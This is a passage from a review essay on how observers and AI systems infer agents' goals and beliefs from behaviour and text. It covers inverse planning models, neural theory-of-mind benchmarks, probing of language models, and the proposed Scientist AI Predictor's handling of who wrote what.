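The third path is very inefficient, but the agent explanation is still more probable because simple reactions would rarely take the system to such an awkward place. The method also classified a system that turned right whenever it met a wall as a device, because that rule predicts its movements better than any of the four goals, even though an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

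The result for random movement shows how much the conclusion depends on which explanations are compared. Recording 100 random moves takes 200 bits with no model and more with either explanation, so both are worse than none. The probability of 0.92 for a device means only that the device explanation was the less bad of the two.

The list also has to include the right sort of agent, or the observer will miss some agents. In the fourth path, the system changes its goal partway, as Baker and colleagues' M2 allows. When Orseau and colleagues used agents that never change goals, the agent explanation took 133 bits instead of 44, and the device explanation became the better one.

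There is also no neutral way to set the priors. One option is to give each explanation a prior of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, as the example with the dot did for the planner. But a program for a device can contain a planner, so the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed the length of that planner in bits, however much behaviour the observer sees. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite problem, because if the time spent planning isn't counted against the agent explanation, nearly everything may look like an agent. They would then have to penalise agents to compensate. They did not compare their method with human judgements, so it shows how an observer could make the decision but not how people actually make it.

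### What people infer from movement and from objects

Some evidence suggests that people compare whole types of mind. Burger and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental inference* (2020), modelled mind perception as Bayesian inference over different models of how a mind produces behaviour. Participants watched short videos in the style of Heider and Simmel's film and, after a few seconds, could accurately judge what the actor could represent. The same logic could separate agents from objects, but participants in this study judged only what kind of mind the actor had.

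People probably don't run the full comparison on everything that moves. Gao, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, propose that the visual system first searches the whole scene at once for features of goal-directed movement, then selects some of the candidates for intention inference. In this account, surface cues direct attention to possible agents, and people then use inverse planning, which is slower, to work out what those agents are doing.

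An observer can also detect an agent that has already left. Someone who finds a stack of rocks in the woods will usually conclude that a person built it. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning*, modelled this inference with a physics simulation that estimates how likely a scene is to arise naturally. They found that people's judgements depend on the physical process that could have produced the scene as well as on how it looks.

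Suppose a walker finds a neat row of stones. In this invented example, the walker thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance somebody had arranged stones there. A person arranging stones would produce a row like this one time in a thousand, and natural processes would produce one one time in a million. Seeing the row therefore shifts the odds from 99 to 1 against a person having arranged the stones to about 10 to 1 in favour. If the stones lie in a gully where rolling stones collect, natural processes might also produce the row one time in a thousand, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1 against.

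Studies reviewed by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) fit this pattern. People associate order with agents from infancy, but when gravity or another natural force could have created the order, the tendency to infer an agent can disappear or reverse. Mistakes can also count as evidence that a person made something. In visual search tasks, people find block towers with small, humanlike errors faster than perfectly aligned towers. They are also more likely to think an object came from a factory if it is too perfect. A model that inferred agents from order alone would get these cases wrong, because it would rate the most regular object as the most likely to have been made by a person.

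### Reconstructing what an unseen person did

Once observers know that somebody was there, they can try to work out what that person was doing. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* (2020), give the example of a chewed pencil, which suggests that its owner was anxious. They proposed that people reconstruct the missing actions and then explain them in the usual way. In a fuller study, *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (2022), the same researchers used pictures of a room with up to three doors, three possible goals and a pile of cookie crumbs. Their model computes

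P(door, goal | crumbs) ∝ P(door, goal) × sum over paths of P(crumbs | path) × P(path | door, goal)

The last term is the forward planner from the maze models. The term before it describes how actions leave traces. The model assumes that the person was equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point on the path, so crumbs in a given square have a probability of 0.2 if a five-step path included that square, and 0.1 if a ten-step path did. Finding crumbs in a square rules out any path that missed it.

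For 23 rooms, forty people judged which door the person had used and which goal they were heading for. The researchers set the model's parameters before collecting the data, and its predictions correlated with the average judgements at 0.94. A cue-based model that used the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and goals reached only 0.49, despite being trained on people's answers.

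In a second experiment, 40 other participants drew the path they thought the person had taken. The proportions of drawn paths that used each door and reached each goal correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgements. This fits the idea that people judge doors and goals by imagining paths, although both groups could have judged the doors and goals first, with the second group then drawing paths to match.

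The third experiment is closest to a decision about whether an agent was involved. Each of 15 rooms contained two piles of crumbs, and 40 participants judged whether one person or two had been there. If no efficient path passes through both piles, two people are more likely. The model's correlation with their judgments was 0.76, with a wide confidence interval (0.43 to 0.91), compared with 0.19 for the cue-based model. The main model fitted worst where the evidence only slightly favoured one answer. The instructions ruled out zero people, so the experiment tests how observers count agents once they accept that there was at least one.

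Children make some of these inferences too. In *The Signature of All Things* (2020), 35 children aged four to six saw pictures of dressers with different drawers left open and matched the pictures to what the person who opened the drawers had in mind. For instance, several open drawers may mean someone was searching without knowing where to look.

### Seeing agents that aren't there

Heider and Simmel's viewers saw a moving triangle as a bully. Baker and colleagues cite a later study in which adults saw minds in such films even when instructed not to. Model comparison may explain why. Viewers have no short physical rule that predicts how the triangle moves, but "it is chasing the small one" predicts it well. A better explanation, that the film-makers moved the shapes to look like a chase, also involves a goal. So the viewers were right that intentions shaped the movements, but they attributed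 those intentions to the triangle rather than the film-makers.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe a theory that people are innately too quick to detect agents, which leads them to see supernatural agents behind order in nature. Part of this tendency could come from not knowing other explanations. Someone who has never heard of a natural process that makes regular patterns will think such patterns very unlikely to arise without an agent.

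False alarms can also be sensible. If overlooking an agent is 20 times as bad as reacting to one that isn't there, it is best to react whenever the probability of an agent is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. An observer who follows this rule will have many false alarms even if every probability is accurate, so frequent false alarms don't show that people are bad at comparing the explanations.

### A real goal or a useful description?

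Even when the agent explanation is more probable, the system may contain nothing that corresponds to a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and treat the probability of an agent as relative to the observer's knowledge and assumptions. They consider a thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a clearer case. The network only reacts to the current position, and can play well without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is still a much shorter description than the mechanical one, which is a huge list of numbers. *The intentional stance as structure learning* (Dindo, Donnarumma and colleagues, 2015) likewise treats beliefs and desires as a simple stand-in for the true causes of behaviour, one that observers refine as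 they interact with others.

*Discovering Agents* proposes a stricter test, which is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A mouse looking for cheese would change its route if it knew the ice had become slipperier. This test can distinguish between systems that have behaved identically so far, but the observer must change the situation or wait for it to change.

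Passing that test would still leave several possible mechanisms. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to detect agency, partly because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. For example, an agent that tries to keep a wide range of actions and states open can perform as well as one that maximises a reward. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind behavioural tests, and also those behind attempts to find goals in a system's internal states.

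The issue has become practical for AI. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the intentional stance as increasingly useful for predicting AI agents, but calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough that both can be measured. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer such a definition for belief. They ask whether a single number, inferred from some of a language model's answers about a case, predicts its other answers about that case.

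They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. For each yes-or-no decision, the researchers assumed

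log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of z

where z, between 0 and 1, is the inferred degree of belief, and a and b are fitted for each prompt, with b above zero. A stronger belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, z inferred from one type of answer ranked the other type correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second latent number gave no detectable improvement. Predictions for the best models also stayed accurate in new areas and for new kinds of decision. For example, a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the chance of winning is above one in three, and the same threshold applies to a test when missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. The strongest models treated such choices similarly, while weaker ones often bet only at higher confidence.

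A model's belief of this kind can change from one attempt at a case to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times from the same starting point, and about half the variation in the probabilities the models then gave depended on which line of reasoning they had followed.

The researchers acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A spam filter also gives each message a single score and acts when the score passes a threshold, but it can't use that score to decide on a new bet described in words, as the stronger language models could. The study covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts. In many of the prompts, the researchers specified the payoffs or the threshold, so success there shows that the models could combine an estimate with somebody else's aims, not that they have aims of their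 own.

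## Whether trained neural networks learn to represent goals and beliefs

Researchers build variables for goals and beliefs into inverse planning models, but a neural network starts without them. It turns inputs into outputs through many simple numerical steps, and training adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between those steps, until the outputs fit the data. A network trained on records of what people or other agents do may develop internal variables that correspond to their goals and beliefs, or it may just learn many shortcuts that predict behaviour without representing either.

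Suppose a network trained on thousands of walks correctly predicts that a woman will go to the station. It may have learned only that most people on that street go there. If workmen then block the street and the network predicts her detour, it has learned something that applies beyond its training cases. A researcher can test whether it represents her goal by looking for an internal variable that tracks her destination, changing it from "station" to "home", and checking whether the predicted route changes to match.

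A variable can pass this test even if the network doesn't infer goals and beliefs by inverting a planner. The network may instead rely on separate cues, in which case it would fail in layouts where none of them applied. The question doesn't arise for hybrids such as AutoToM, because Zhang and colleagues gave it explicit variables for mental states.

### A network that learns from watching

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a network that learns to predict the behaviour of agents in small mazes. Its character net condenses an agent's behaviour in earlier mazes into a short list of numbers. Its mental state net does the same for the agent's behaviour so far in the current maze. The prediction net combines both lists with the layout of the maze to predict which object the agent will end up taking, which squares it is likely to visit and the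 probability of each next move. Training adjusts all three parts together to improve these predictions. In most of the experiments, the training data don't state the agents' goals or beliefs.

The weights play the part of a prior, since they hold what the network has learned about agents in general, and the numbers for a particular agent play the part of a posterior. In the simplest experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues could check this comparison exactly. Each agent chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. A setting α controlled how predictable the agents in a population were. After n observed actions, Bayes' rule gives

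P(action) = (times observed + α) / (n + 5α)

With α at 0.01, seeing an agent step left once raises the probability that it will do so again from 0.2 to 0.96. With α at 3, the same step raises it only to 0.25. ToMnet's predictions came close to the exact Bayesian values for whichever population it had trained on. The result shows that a network can learn Bayesian inference from examples, but these agents had no goals, so there was no planner to invert.

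In the next experiment, each agent preferred one of four objects and took the best route to it. After watching an agent in one maze, ToMnet could predict roughly where the agent would go in another. Rabinowitz and colleagues penalised movement heavily for a fifth of the agents, which usually took whatever was nearest. If an agent had gone a long way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the orange object from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had made only a short trip to a green one, ToMnet predicted that it would probably take something nearby. The naive utility calculus implies the same two predictions. But the researchers generated the test mazes the same way as the training mazes, so a large enough set of cues could also have produced these predictions.

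When ToMnet's character net could use only two numbers per agent, those numbers grouped the agents by the object they preferred. In a later experiment, where the agents were themselves neural networks, the character numbers were hard to interpret until the researchers penalised the character net for storing more information than it needed. Agents that could see but had no memory then split into two unexpected clusters. When the researchers fed the average of each cluster into the prediction net, one average produced clockwise paths and the other anticlockwise ones, because some of these agents explored by keeping to the left-hand wall and others by keeping to the right. An unlabelled variable therefore controlled ToMnet's predictions, although it represented a habit rather than a goal or a belief.

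### A false-belief test in a maze

Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a maze version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent that prefers a blue object sees it, but has to visit another square before taking it. When the agent reaches that square, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent can see only two squares in each direction. If the blue object is farther away, the agent misses the swap and heads back to where the object used to be.

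ToMnet had the whole maze as input, including every swap, yet it predicted that agents would go back to the old place when the swap had happened out of their sight. It slightly overestimated how much distant swaps affected an agent's next move, so it had not learned exactly how far agents could see. When the researchers trained it on agents with different fields of view, it inferred from their past behaviour how far each one could see.

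ToMnet made similar predictions even when its training included no swaps. This is generalisation, but it does not require a variable for belief. A network would make much the same predictions if it had learned that an agent's next move depends on the agent's current heading and what is nearby. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could change an internal variable for where the agent thinks the object is, leave everything else alone, and see whether the predicted path changes.

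In a further experiment, ToMnet did predict beliefs explicitly. The agents were trained to report where they thought each object was, and these reports served as labels for training ToMnet. The result shows that behaviour contains enough information to recover such beliefs, but not that a network trained only to predict behaviour isolates them.

A replication in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion. Its version of ToMnet also predicted paths accurately, including in a test modelled on Sally-Anne, but the paper attributes this mostly to patterns in the training data. About a tenth of that data consisted of false-belief scenarios.

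ToMnet also needs far more data than a child. Mao and colleagues cite Jara-Ettinger's point that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Researchers still use the design, for instance in *ToMCAT* (2025), which extends it to predicting several kinds of teammate.

### Testing networks on new situations

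*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a harder test of generalisation, with 8,400 short animations. Each trial shows how a character behaves, then shows the same character again, usually in a new setting. The model rates how surprising the new behaviour is. It is right if it rates a version that conflicts with the character's preferences, with efficient action or with physics as more surprising than one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The trials cover preferences between objects, efficient routes, obstacles hidden from view, and the effort a character will make for a goal. The effort trials copy the design that Liu and colleagues used with ten-month-olds.

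The researchers compared two models. One was an inverse planning model that included a physics simulator. The other was ToMnet extended with a graph neural network, which represents each object or obstacle as a node and passes information between nodes. Both models received the exact positions of everything in the scene.

| What the test trials had in common with training | Extended ToMnet | Inverse planning |
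|---|---|---|
| Same types of trial | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Same scenario, new type of trial | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| New scenario | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The average for individual human raters was 0.91, so the network did about as well as a person on familiar types of trial. But its errors did not resemble people's. Its accuracy across trial types correlated only 0.06 with human accuracy, compared with 0.55 for inverse planning.

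In two types of preference trial, the less preferred object was always behind the harder obstacle in the test video. The network scored 1.00 on both, apparently because it had learned that characters avoid hard obstacles. Its scores fell to 0.57 and 0.67 when the two objects were equally easy to reach and it had to rely on the character's earlier choices. In another type of trial, the surprising video showed a character passing through a wall. When training left out this type, the network scored 0.05, meaning that it nearly always rated the possible route as more surprising.

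This is good evidence of separate cues, but weaker evidence about what networks in general can learn. The inverse planning model started with a planner, a physics simulator and the assumption that characters want objects, whereas the network had to learn all of this from 1,920 training trials. Shu and colleagues suggest that training the network on other material first might help.

### Comparing networks with infants

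*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned classic infant experiments into animations that both infants and machines can watch. In the preference task, a shape goes eight times to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then trade places. An observer who has understood that the shape wants a particular object should expect it to go to that object's new location, while one who has learned only the shape's usual path should expect it to go to the other object.

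In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues applied an inverse planning model that learns about each agent from one trial to the next. It estimates the agent's β and how likely the agent is to choose each object, so it can adjust to an agent that wanders. In a simple version with two objects and no initial preference, eight trips to one object would raise the estimated probability that the agent chooses it next from 0.5 to 0.9. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model rated the expected outcome as more plausible than the unexpected one. Guessing would score 50.

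| What the observer has to understand | Inverse planning | Three neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents want objects, not places | 99.7 | 26.3 to 48.3 |
| A preference belongs to one agent | 99.2 | 48.2 to 50.3 |
| An agent settles for another object if it can't reach its favourite | 99.7 | 74.0 to 81.6 |
| Agents fetch a key only when they need it | 98.5 | 67.0 to 79.9 |
| Agents take efficient routes | 96.0 | 82.5 to 88.8 |

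A score of 26.3 is well below chance, which suggests that this network had learned where the shape usually went rather than what it wanted. The higher efficiency scores come mostly from two subtasks where it is enough to expect a direct route. On these, one network scored above 99 and beat inverse planning. But the networks apparently had not learned which agents take direct routes. When they had to take into account whether a particular agent had been efficient before, their scores fell to between 50.1 and 73.8, compared with 96.6 for inverse planning.

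Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the exact state of each maze, whereas the networks in the original benchmark worked from images. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but working from images would not by itself make a network score far below chance.

Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, later narrowed the gap by combining a graph neural network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They report the best results so far on three of the five tasks, with improvements of up to 48.9 per cent, and a better ability to connect preferences with particular agents. The improvements must be over earlier networks, because inverse planning had left almost no room for improvement. Better generalisation of this kind is evidence that the network doesn't rely only on the crudest cues, but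 it doesn't show whether the network contains anything like a planner.

The infants' results complicate their comparison with neural networks. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds over video calls, with 58 infants in the larger of two experiments. The infants looked longer when an agent went to a different object than before (p = 0.049) and when a previously efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the neural networks they tested did not capture the knowledge behind these responses.

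However, the infants' looking times showed no reliable difference when they had to connect a preference with a particular agent, or when the preferred object had become impossible to reach. Inverse planning scored above 99 on both tasks. The infants may have had expectations that their looking times did not reveal, but a near-perfect score on this benchmark does not mean that a model behaves like an infant.

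These networks are small by the standards of late 2026, and most learned only from the benchmarks' own animations. Their failures show that training a network to predict movement does not guarantee a general understanding of goals, though a larger network with broader training might succeed.

### Giving a network beliefs and desires to fill in

Recent work has also tried specifying which variables the network should represent. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat. All the places were open, but a pedestrian could wrongly believe that up to five were closed. Pedestrians never headed for places they believed were closed. Because the researchers had written the simulation, they knew every pedestrian's preferences and beliefs and could train the network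 to predict them.

The network compares a pedestrian's long-term habits with their recent walks. Someone who has stopped going to a favourite place, for example, may think it has closed. The final stage predicts the destination using only the predicted desires, the predicted beliefs and the current path, so the pedestrian's history can affect the prediction only through those desires and beliefs.

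To see whether this structure helps, Doering and colleagues tested the network on combinations of false beliefs that it had not seen in training. Halfway along the path, it predicted the destination correctly 34.4 per cent of the time. A network trained on the same labels, but able to use the raw history for its final prediction, was correct 28.5 per cent of the time, and one trained without the labels 26.3 per cent. The benefit from the labels suggests that training a network only to predict destinations does not make it form equally useful variables for beliefs and desires.

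An inverse planning model did about as well as the structured network at this point, with 34.0 per cent. Once the whole path was visible, the inverse planning model reached 94.4 per cent and the network 51.9 per cent. The researchers had given the inverse planning model an accurate account of how the pedestrians walk, whereas the network had to learn this. They also attribute the gap to the network's averaging over the whole path, which reduces the influence of the final steps.

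The researchers then altered the network's internal variables. Replacing a pedestrian's inferred desires with a desire for a different kind of place raised the probability of going to that kind of place by about 0.34 on average. A milder change, which used the average desires the network had inferred for trips to that kind of place, raised it by about 0.15. Changing a belief had much less effect. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed lowered the probability of going there by only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulation goes to a place they believe is closed.

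The network was also poor at detecting which places a pedestrian thought were closed, and removing the belief part changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. It therefore has a working variable for desires but only a weak one for beliefs. The researchers specified both variables, so neither is evidence that networks develop such variables by learning to predict. The network also learns to map paths directly to mental states instead of inverting a planner.

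### The authors behind a text

A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that inferring who the writer is helps with this, because people usually write for a reason. The training data contain many contradictions because different people wrote them, but a single document is usually more consistent. If a writer claims that root vegetables are sentient, they will probably express other unusual beliefs about vegetables, and a model that can infer those beliefs will predict the rest of the document better.

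Andreas describes the process that produces a text in three steps. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, which lead to an intention I to communicate something, which in turn leads to the words U:

(B, D) → I → U

A language model receives only the words. The hypothesis is that it still forms internal variables that correspond to some of the earlier steps, and that these variables affect what it writes next. The beliefs represented this way are those of an imagined author. They can change from one document to the next, and the model as a whole need not share any of them.

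Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. One type of author believes a set of statements A, a second believes a different set B, and a third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists ten statements its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labels showing which type of author wrote each one.

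Bayes' rule can be used to predict such an article. Suppose that A and B are equally large and have nothing in common. An author who believes everything then has a 1 in 32 chance of choosing all of the first five statements from A, while an author who believes only A is certain to do so. If all five come from A, the odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author believes only A rather than everything. On these assumptions, the best possible guess about the author after five statements would be right 97.9 per cent of the time.

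Andreas trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to identify the author from the network's internal state at the fifth token (tokens are the units of text the network reads). The probe was right 98 per cent of the time on new articles. When Andreas set the internal state to its average for articles by authors who believe only A, the network produced text of that type 89 per cent of the time. The network had therefore learned a variable for the author's beliefs from text alone, and changing it changed the output. But these authors have no goals or plans, so the network had no planning to invert.

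Radford and colleagues found a similar result with real text in 2017, in an experiment that Andreas reviews. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without giving it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable, and predicted a simplified positive-or-negative version of the ratings with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing the unit at a very high or very low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

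This unit fits Andreas's hypothesis, because reviewers intend to express an attitude. It also fits a simpler description, that the network tracks the tone of the text so far and continues it. Inverse planning would require more, such as inferring that a reviewer who praises a rival product in every paragraph may want to sell it. The experiment shows that a latent variable affects the output, but it does not establish that the network inverts a model of planning or that it relies on a collection of unrelated cues.

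### What characters believe

Stories add another difficulty, because their characters can believe things that neither the author nor the reader believes. Andreas gives an example from a further-trained version of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Pat is about to watch a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. When the text described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. The model's text distinguished Pat's belief from the facts, but the model may just have associated physicists with correct answers about physics.

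*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) makes the stronger claim that such models have internal representations of what others believe. To test this claim with a probe, researchers need stories in which a character's belief differs from the facts. If Sally is right about where the marble is, a probe that seems to detect her belief may only be detecting the marble's location. Even when the two differ, the model might contain information about her belief without using it.

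Changing the variable is therefore more informative. If a researcher changes the variable for Sally's belief from the box to the basket, the model should predict that she will look in the basket, while its answer about where the marble actually is should stay the same. That would show that the model has a belief variable with the right effects. Showing that it has an inverted planner would also require evidence that this variable combines with her goal. If Sally wanted to avoid the marble, the same change should lead the model to predict that she will go to the box.

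Smolin and Wilder provide a different kind of evidence. They used a language model's answers, rather than its internal states, to get a single number for its belief. That number described the model's own estimate rather than that of a character.

### Small changes to familiar tests

Most studies of theory of mind in language models have examined only the models' answers to written tests, and *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* describes the results as mixed. The training data may include thousands of versions of the Sally-Anne story along with the right answer, so a correct reply to the standard version is weak evidence of anything more than memory.

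The story makes a better test if the box and the basket are made of glass. Sally can then see the marble as soon as she comes back, so she will look in the basket. A model that has memorised the usual story will still answer "the box", while a model that works out what Sally can see will answer "the basket". People find this easy because they apply the same understanding of sight and belief to both versions.

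According to Doering and colleagues, some early reports found that language models did about as well as people on false-belief tests, but later studies found that small changes to the tasks could make the models fail, and that they scored below people on broader benchmarks. The best known of these later studies is Tomer Ullman's 2023 paper on trivial alterations to such tasks. These failures suggest that the models had learned cues from the wording of familiar stories. Liao and colleagues' system made errors about characters' beliefs when it had no separate record of what each character had witnessed, which also fits this explanation.

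The studies that Doering and colleagues cite for these weaknesses date from 2022 to 2024, and Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, so these errors don't show that current models would make the same mistakes. Current models also receive much more training after learning to predict text, including on reasoning tasks. If one of them handled every variation of the Sally-Anne story, we could conclude that it generalises well, but not that it had learned to do so from predicting text alone.

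## What a learned world model would need to represent about people

Any variables a language model forms for an author's goals or beliefs are a by-product of predicting words. Scientist AI, a proposed system, would learn from much of the same text but would have to explain it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented it as an alternative to AI agents. The system would build a world model and use it to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the project, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it.

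*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed system whose central component, the Predictor, would take a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and return the probability that it is true. Training would push its answers towards the Bayesian posterior for a broad prior and a fixed set of data. The paper gives requirements and arguments for such a system but no experimental results.

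Most of the data would be text that people wrote. Writing is an action, so the Predictor would face the same problem as the observers in the earlier experiments, who saw what someone did and had to infer why.

### Recording who said what

If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on them would learn to reproduce that claim. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues use this example in *The Scientist AI* to explain why they would change the data before training. Even when a claim is false, it is true that a particular source made it at a particular time. They would therefore store each claim as a communication act, a record that someone said or wrote something.

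Under the 2026 rules, only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. Nearly everything else, including most claims in scientific papers, becomes a communication act with a source, a place of publication and a date. The data can therefore also include sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

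A system trained on such records might still learn only what people tend to say. The design therefore requires that, whenever the data contain "A wrote X", the Predictor include "X is true" among the latent variables it uses to explain the record. A second component, the Explainer, suggests further latent statements, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. Users can then ask whether X is true instead of what somebody would write about it.

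Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central to the best explanations because one fact can account for many records. If a drug works, doctors, patients and researchers writing trial reports will tend to say so, in several languages. A model without that fact would need a separate explanation for each statement.

### Why the truth of a claim is not enough

Suppose that A wrote X, the claim that a certain supplement improves memory, and that X has a prior probability of 0.5. A sincere, well-informed author writes X with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false. An author who profits from the supplement writes X with probability 0.9 either way.

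If the Predictor knows that the author is sincere, the text raises the probability of X to 0.9. If it knows that the author profits, the probability stays at 0.5. If the two types are equally likely, the chance of seeing this text is 0.9 when X is true and 0.5 when X is false, so the probability of X rises only to 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. The full set of probabilities after reading the text is:

| | X is true | X is false |
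|---|---|---|
| Sincere author | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Author who profits | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The text also lowers the probability that the author is sincere from 0.5 to 0.36. If a good trial later shows that X is false, the probability that the author profits rises to 0.9. The truth of X and the author's motive have become linked because each helps explain the same text, just as the student's tastes and expectations became linked in the food-truck example.

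The author matters even more when many people repeat a claim. Suppose ten authors write X. If their motives are independent, the probability of X rises to 0.997. If a single company is paying either all of them or none of them, it rises only to 0.67, and more texts from the same group will not raise it further. To settle the question, the Predictor would need a measurement or a text by someone with different interests.

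Dividing authors into two types is still too simple. A sincere author writes what they believe, which may not be true, and what they believe depends on what they have seen. A fuller version of the inference is

P(X, belief, goal | A wrote X) ∝ P(A wrote X | belief, goal) × P(belief | X, what A could see) × P(goal) × P(X)

This has the same structure as BToM, with writing as the action. Suppose a sincere author has only an even chance of having seen good evidence, and otherwise writes X half the time whether or not it is true. The text then raises the probability of X to 0.7 instead of 0.9. The author's incentives also matter. A seller who admits that the supplement is useless loses money, so such admissions may be very rare. But if sellers are ten times as likely to admit this when it is true, one admission still raises the probability that the supplement is useless from 0.5 to 0.91.

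The design requires only the variable for the truth of X. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues named the author's intentions as another possible cause of "someone wrote X", but they chose not to specify such causes in advance and expected the system to discover them. Whether the Predictor would form a good model of authors therefore depends on what it learns. Training the networks in the previous section to predict behaviour did not reliably produce useful variables for beliefs, which is some reason for caution.

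### What a model of an author would contain

The experiments on human observers suggest what a world model might need in a latent agent, the set of hidden goals, beliefs and ways of choosing that the model uses to explain what someone did. The table lists six components of a latent agent. In every row but the last, the middle column compares how well predictions from models with and without the component correlated with people's judgements.

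| Component | Evidence that observers use it | What it could explain in a text |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Predicting new routes: 0.96 with lasting goals and subgoals, 0.54 with only the latest move | Why a company keeps praising one product |
| Costs | Judging desires: 0.91 with costs, 0.75 without | Why people believe a damaging admission |
| Beliefs | Judging beliefs: 0.78 if the actor can be wrong, −0.02 if it knows everything | How a sincere author can write something false |
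| Perceptual access | Judging desires: 0.90 if the actor learns from what it sees, 0.61 if it doesn't | Why a witness is more reliable than someone repeating a rumour |
| Limits on planning | Judging goals: 0.89 with limited planning, 0.51 with full planning and random slips | Why an author promises a chapter and never writes it |
| Relationships | A model without them could not infer closeness from shared food | Why a friend's review is so kind |

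The evidence is uneven. The figures for limits on planning come from eight people, and some of the simpler models were bound to fail because they could not represent what they were tested on. The list also leaves out habits and temptation. Still, it suggests that a single variable for "reliable source" would not be enough, because the same author can be reliable about what they saw, unreliable about what they sell, and too polite to criticise a friend.

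### From observers' judgements to the causes of behaviour

These results show how people explain behaviour, but a world model also has to predict what people do, which can differ from what observers expect. For example, observers in the commuter experiment may have been too confident that the commuter would take the new shortcut. A world model that copied them might underestimate how often people make mistakes.

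Direct evidence about people's actual goals is more limited. The method that assumes limited planning usually identified people's true goals, but only five people took part in that test. Inverse planning is therefore better established as a model of how people explain each other's behaviour than of why they act.

For a system that learns from text, the first account is useful in its own right, because people often write about one another's motives. Suppose a witness tells a court that a man ran because he was guilty. The Predictor needs to consider what the man wanted and believed to explain why he ran, but to explain the testimony it needs to consider how the witness interpreted his running, even if the witness was wrong. It would therefore need separate models of how people act and how they think others act.

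A learned world model may have difficulty separating a person's mental states from other people's descriptions of them. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the Predictor can only estimate their probability. They expect a latent statement to keep its ordinary meaning because the same words have to fit many paraphrases, translations, measurements and reports. This works well for a statement about a melting point, which anyone can measure. But much of the evidence for "she wanted the job" consists of other people's descriptions, so the variable could end up meaning "people would say that she wanted the job", which would fit most of the same data.

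In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he could not completely rule out that the meanings of latent variables would drift. He suggested checking them against the meanings an ordinary language model would give them. For mental states this check would be weak, because an ordinary language model also learns about them largely from what people write. A better test would be whether the desire inferred for a job applicant predicts what she does in a new situation, such as when the employer offers her the job at half the salary.

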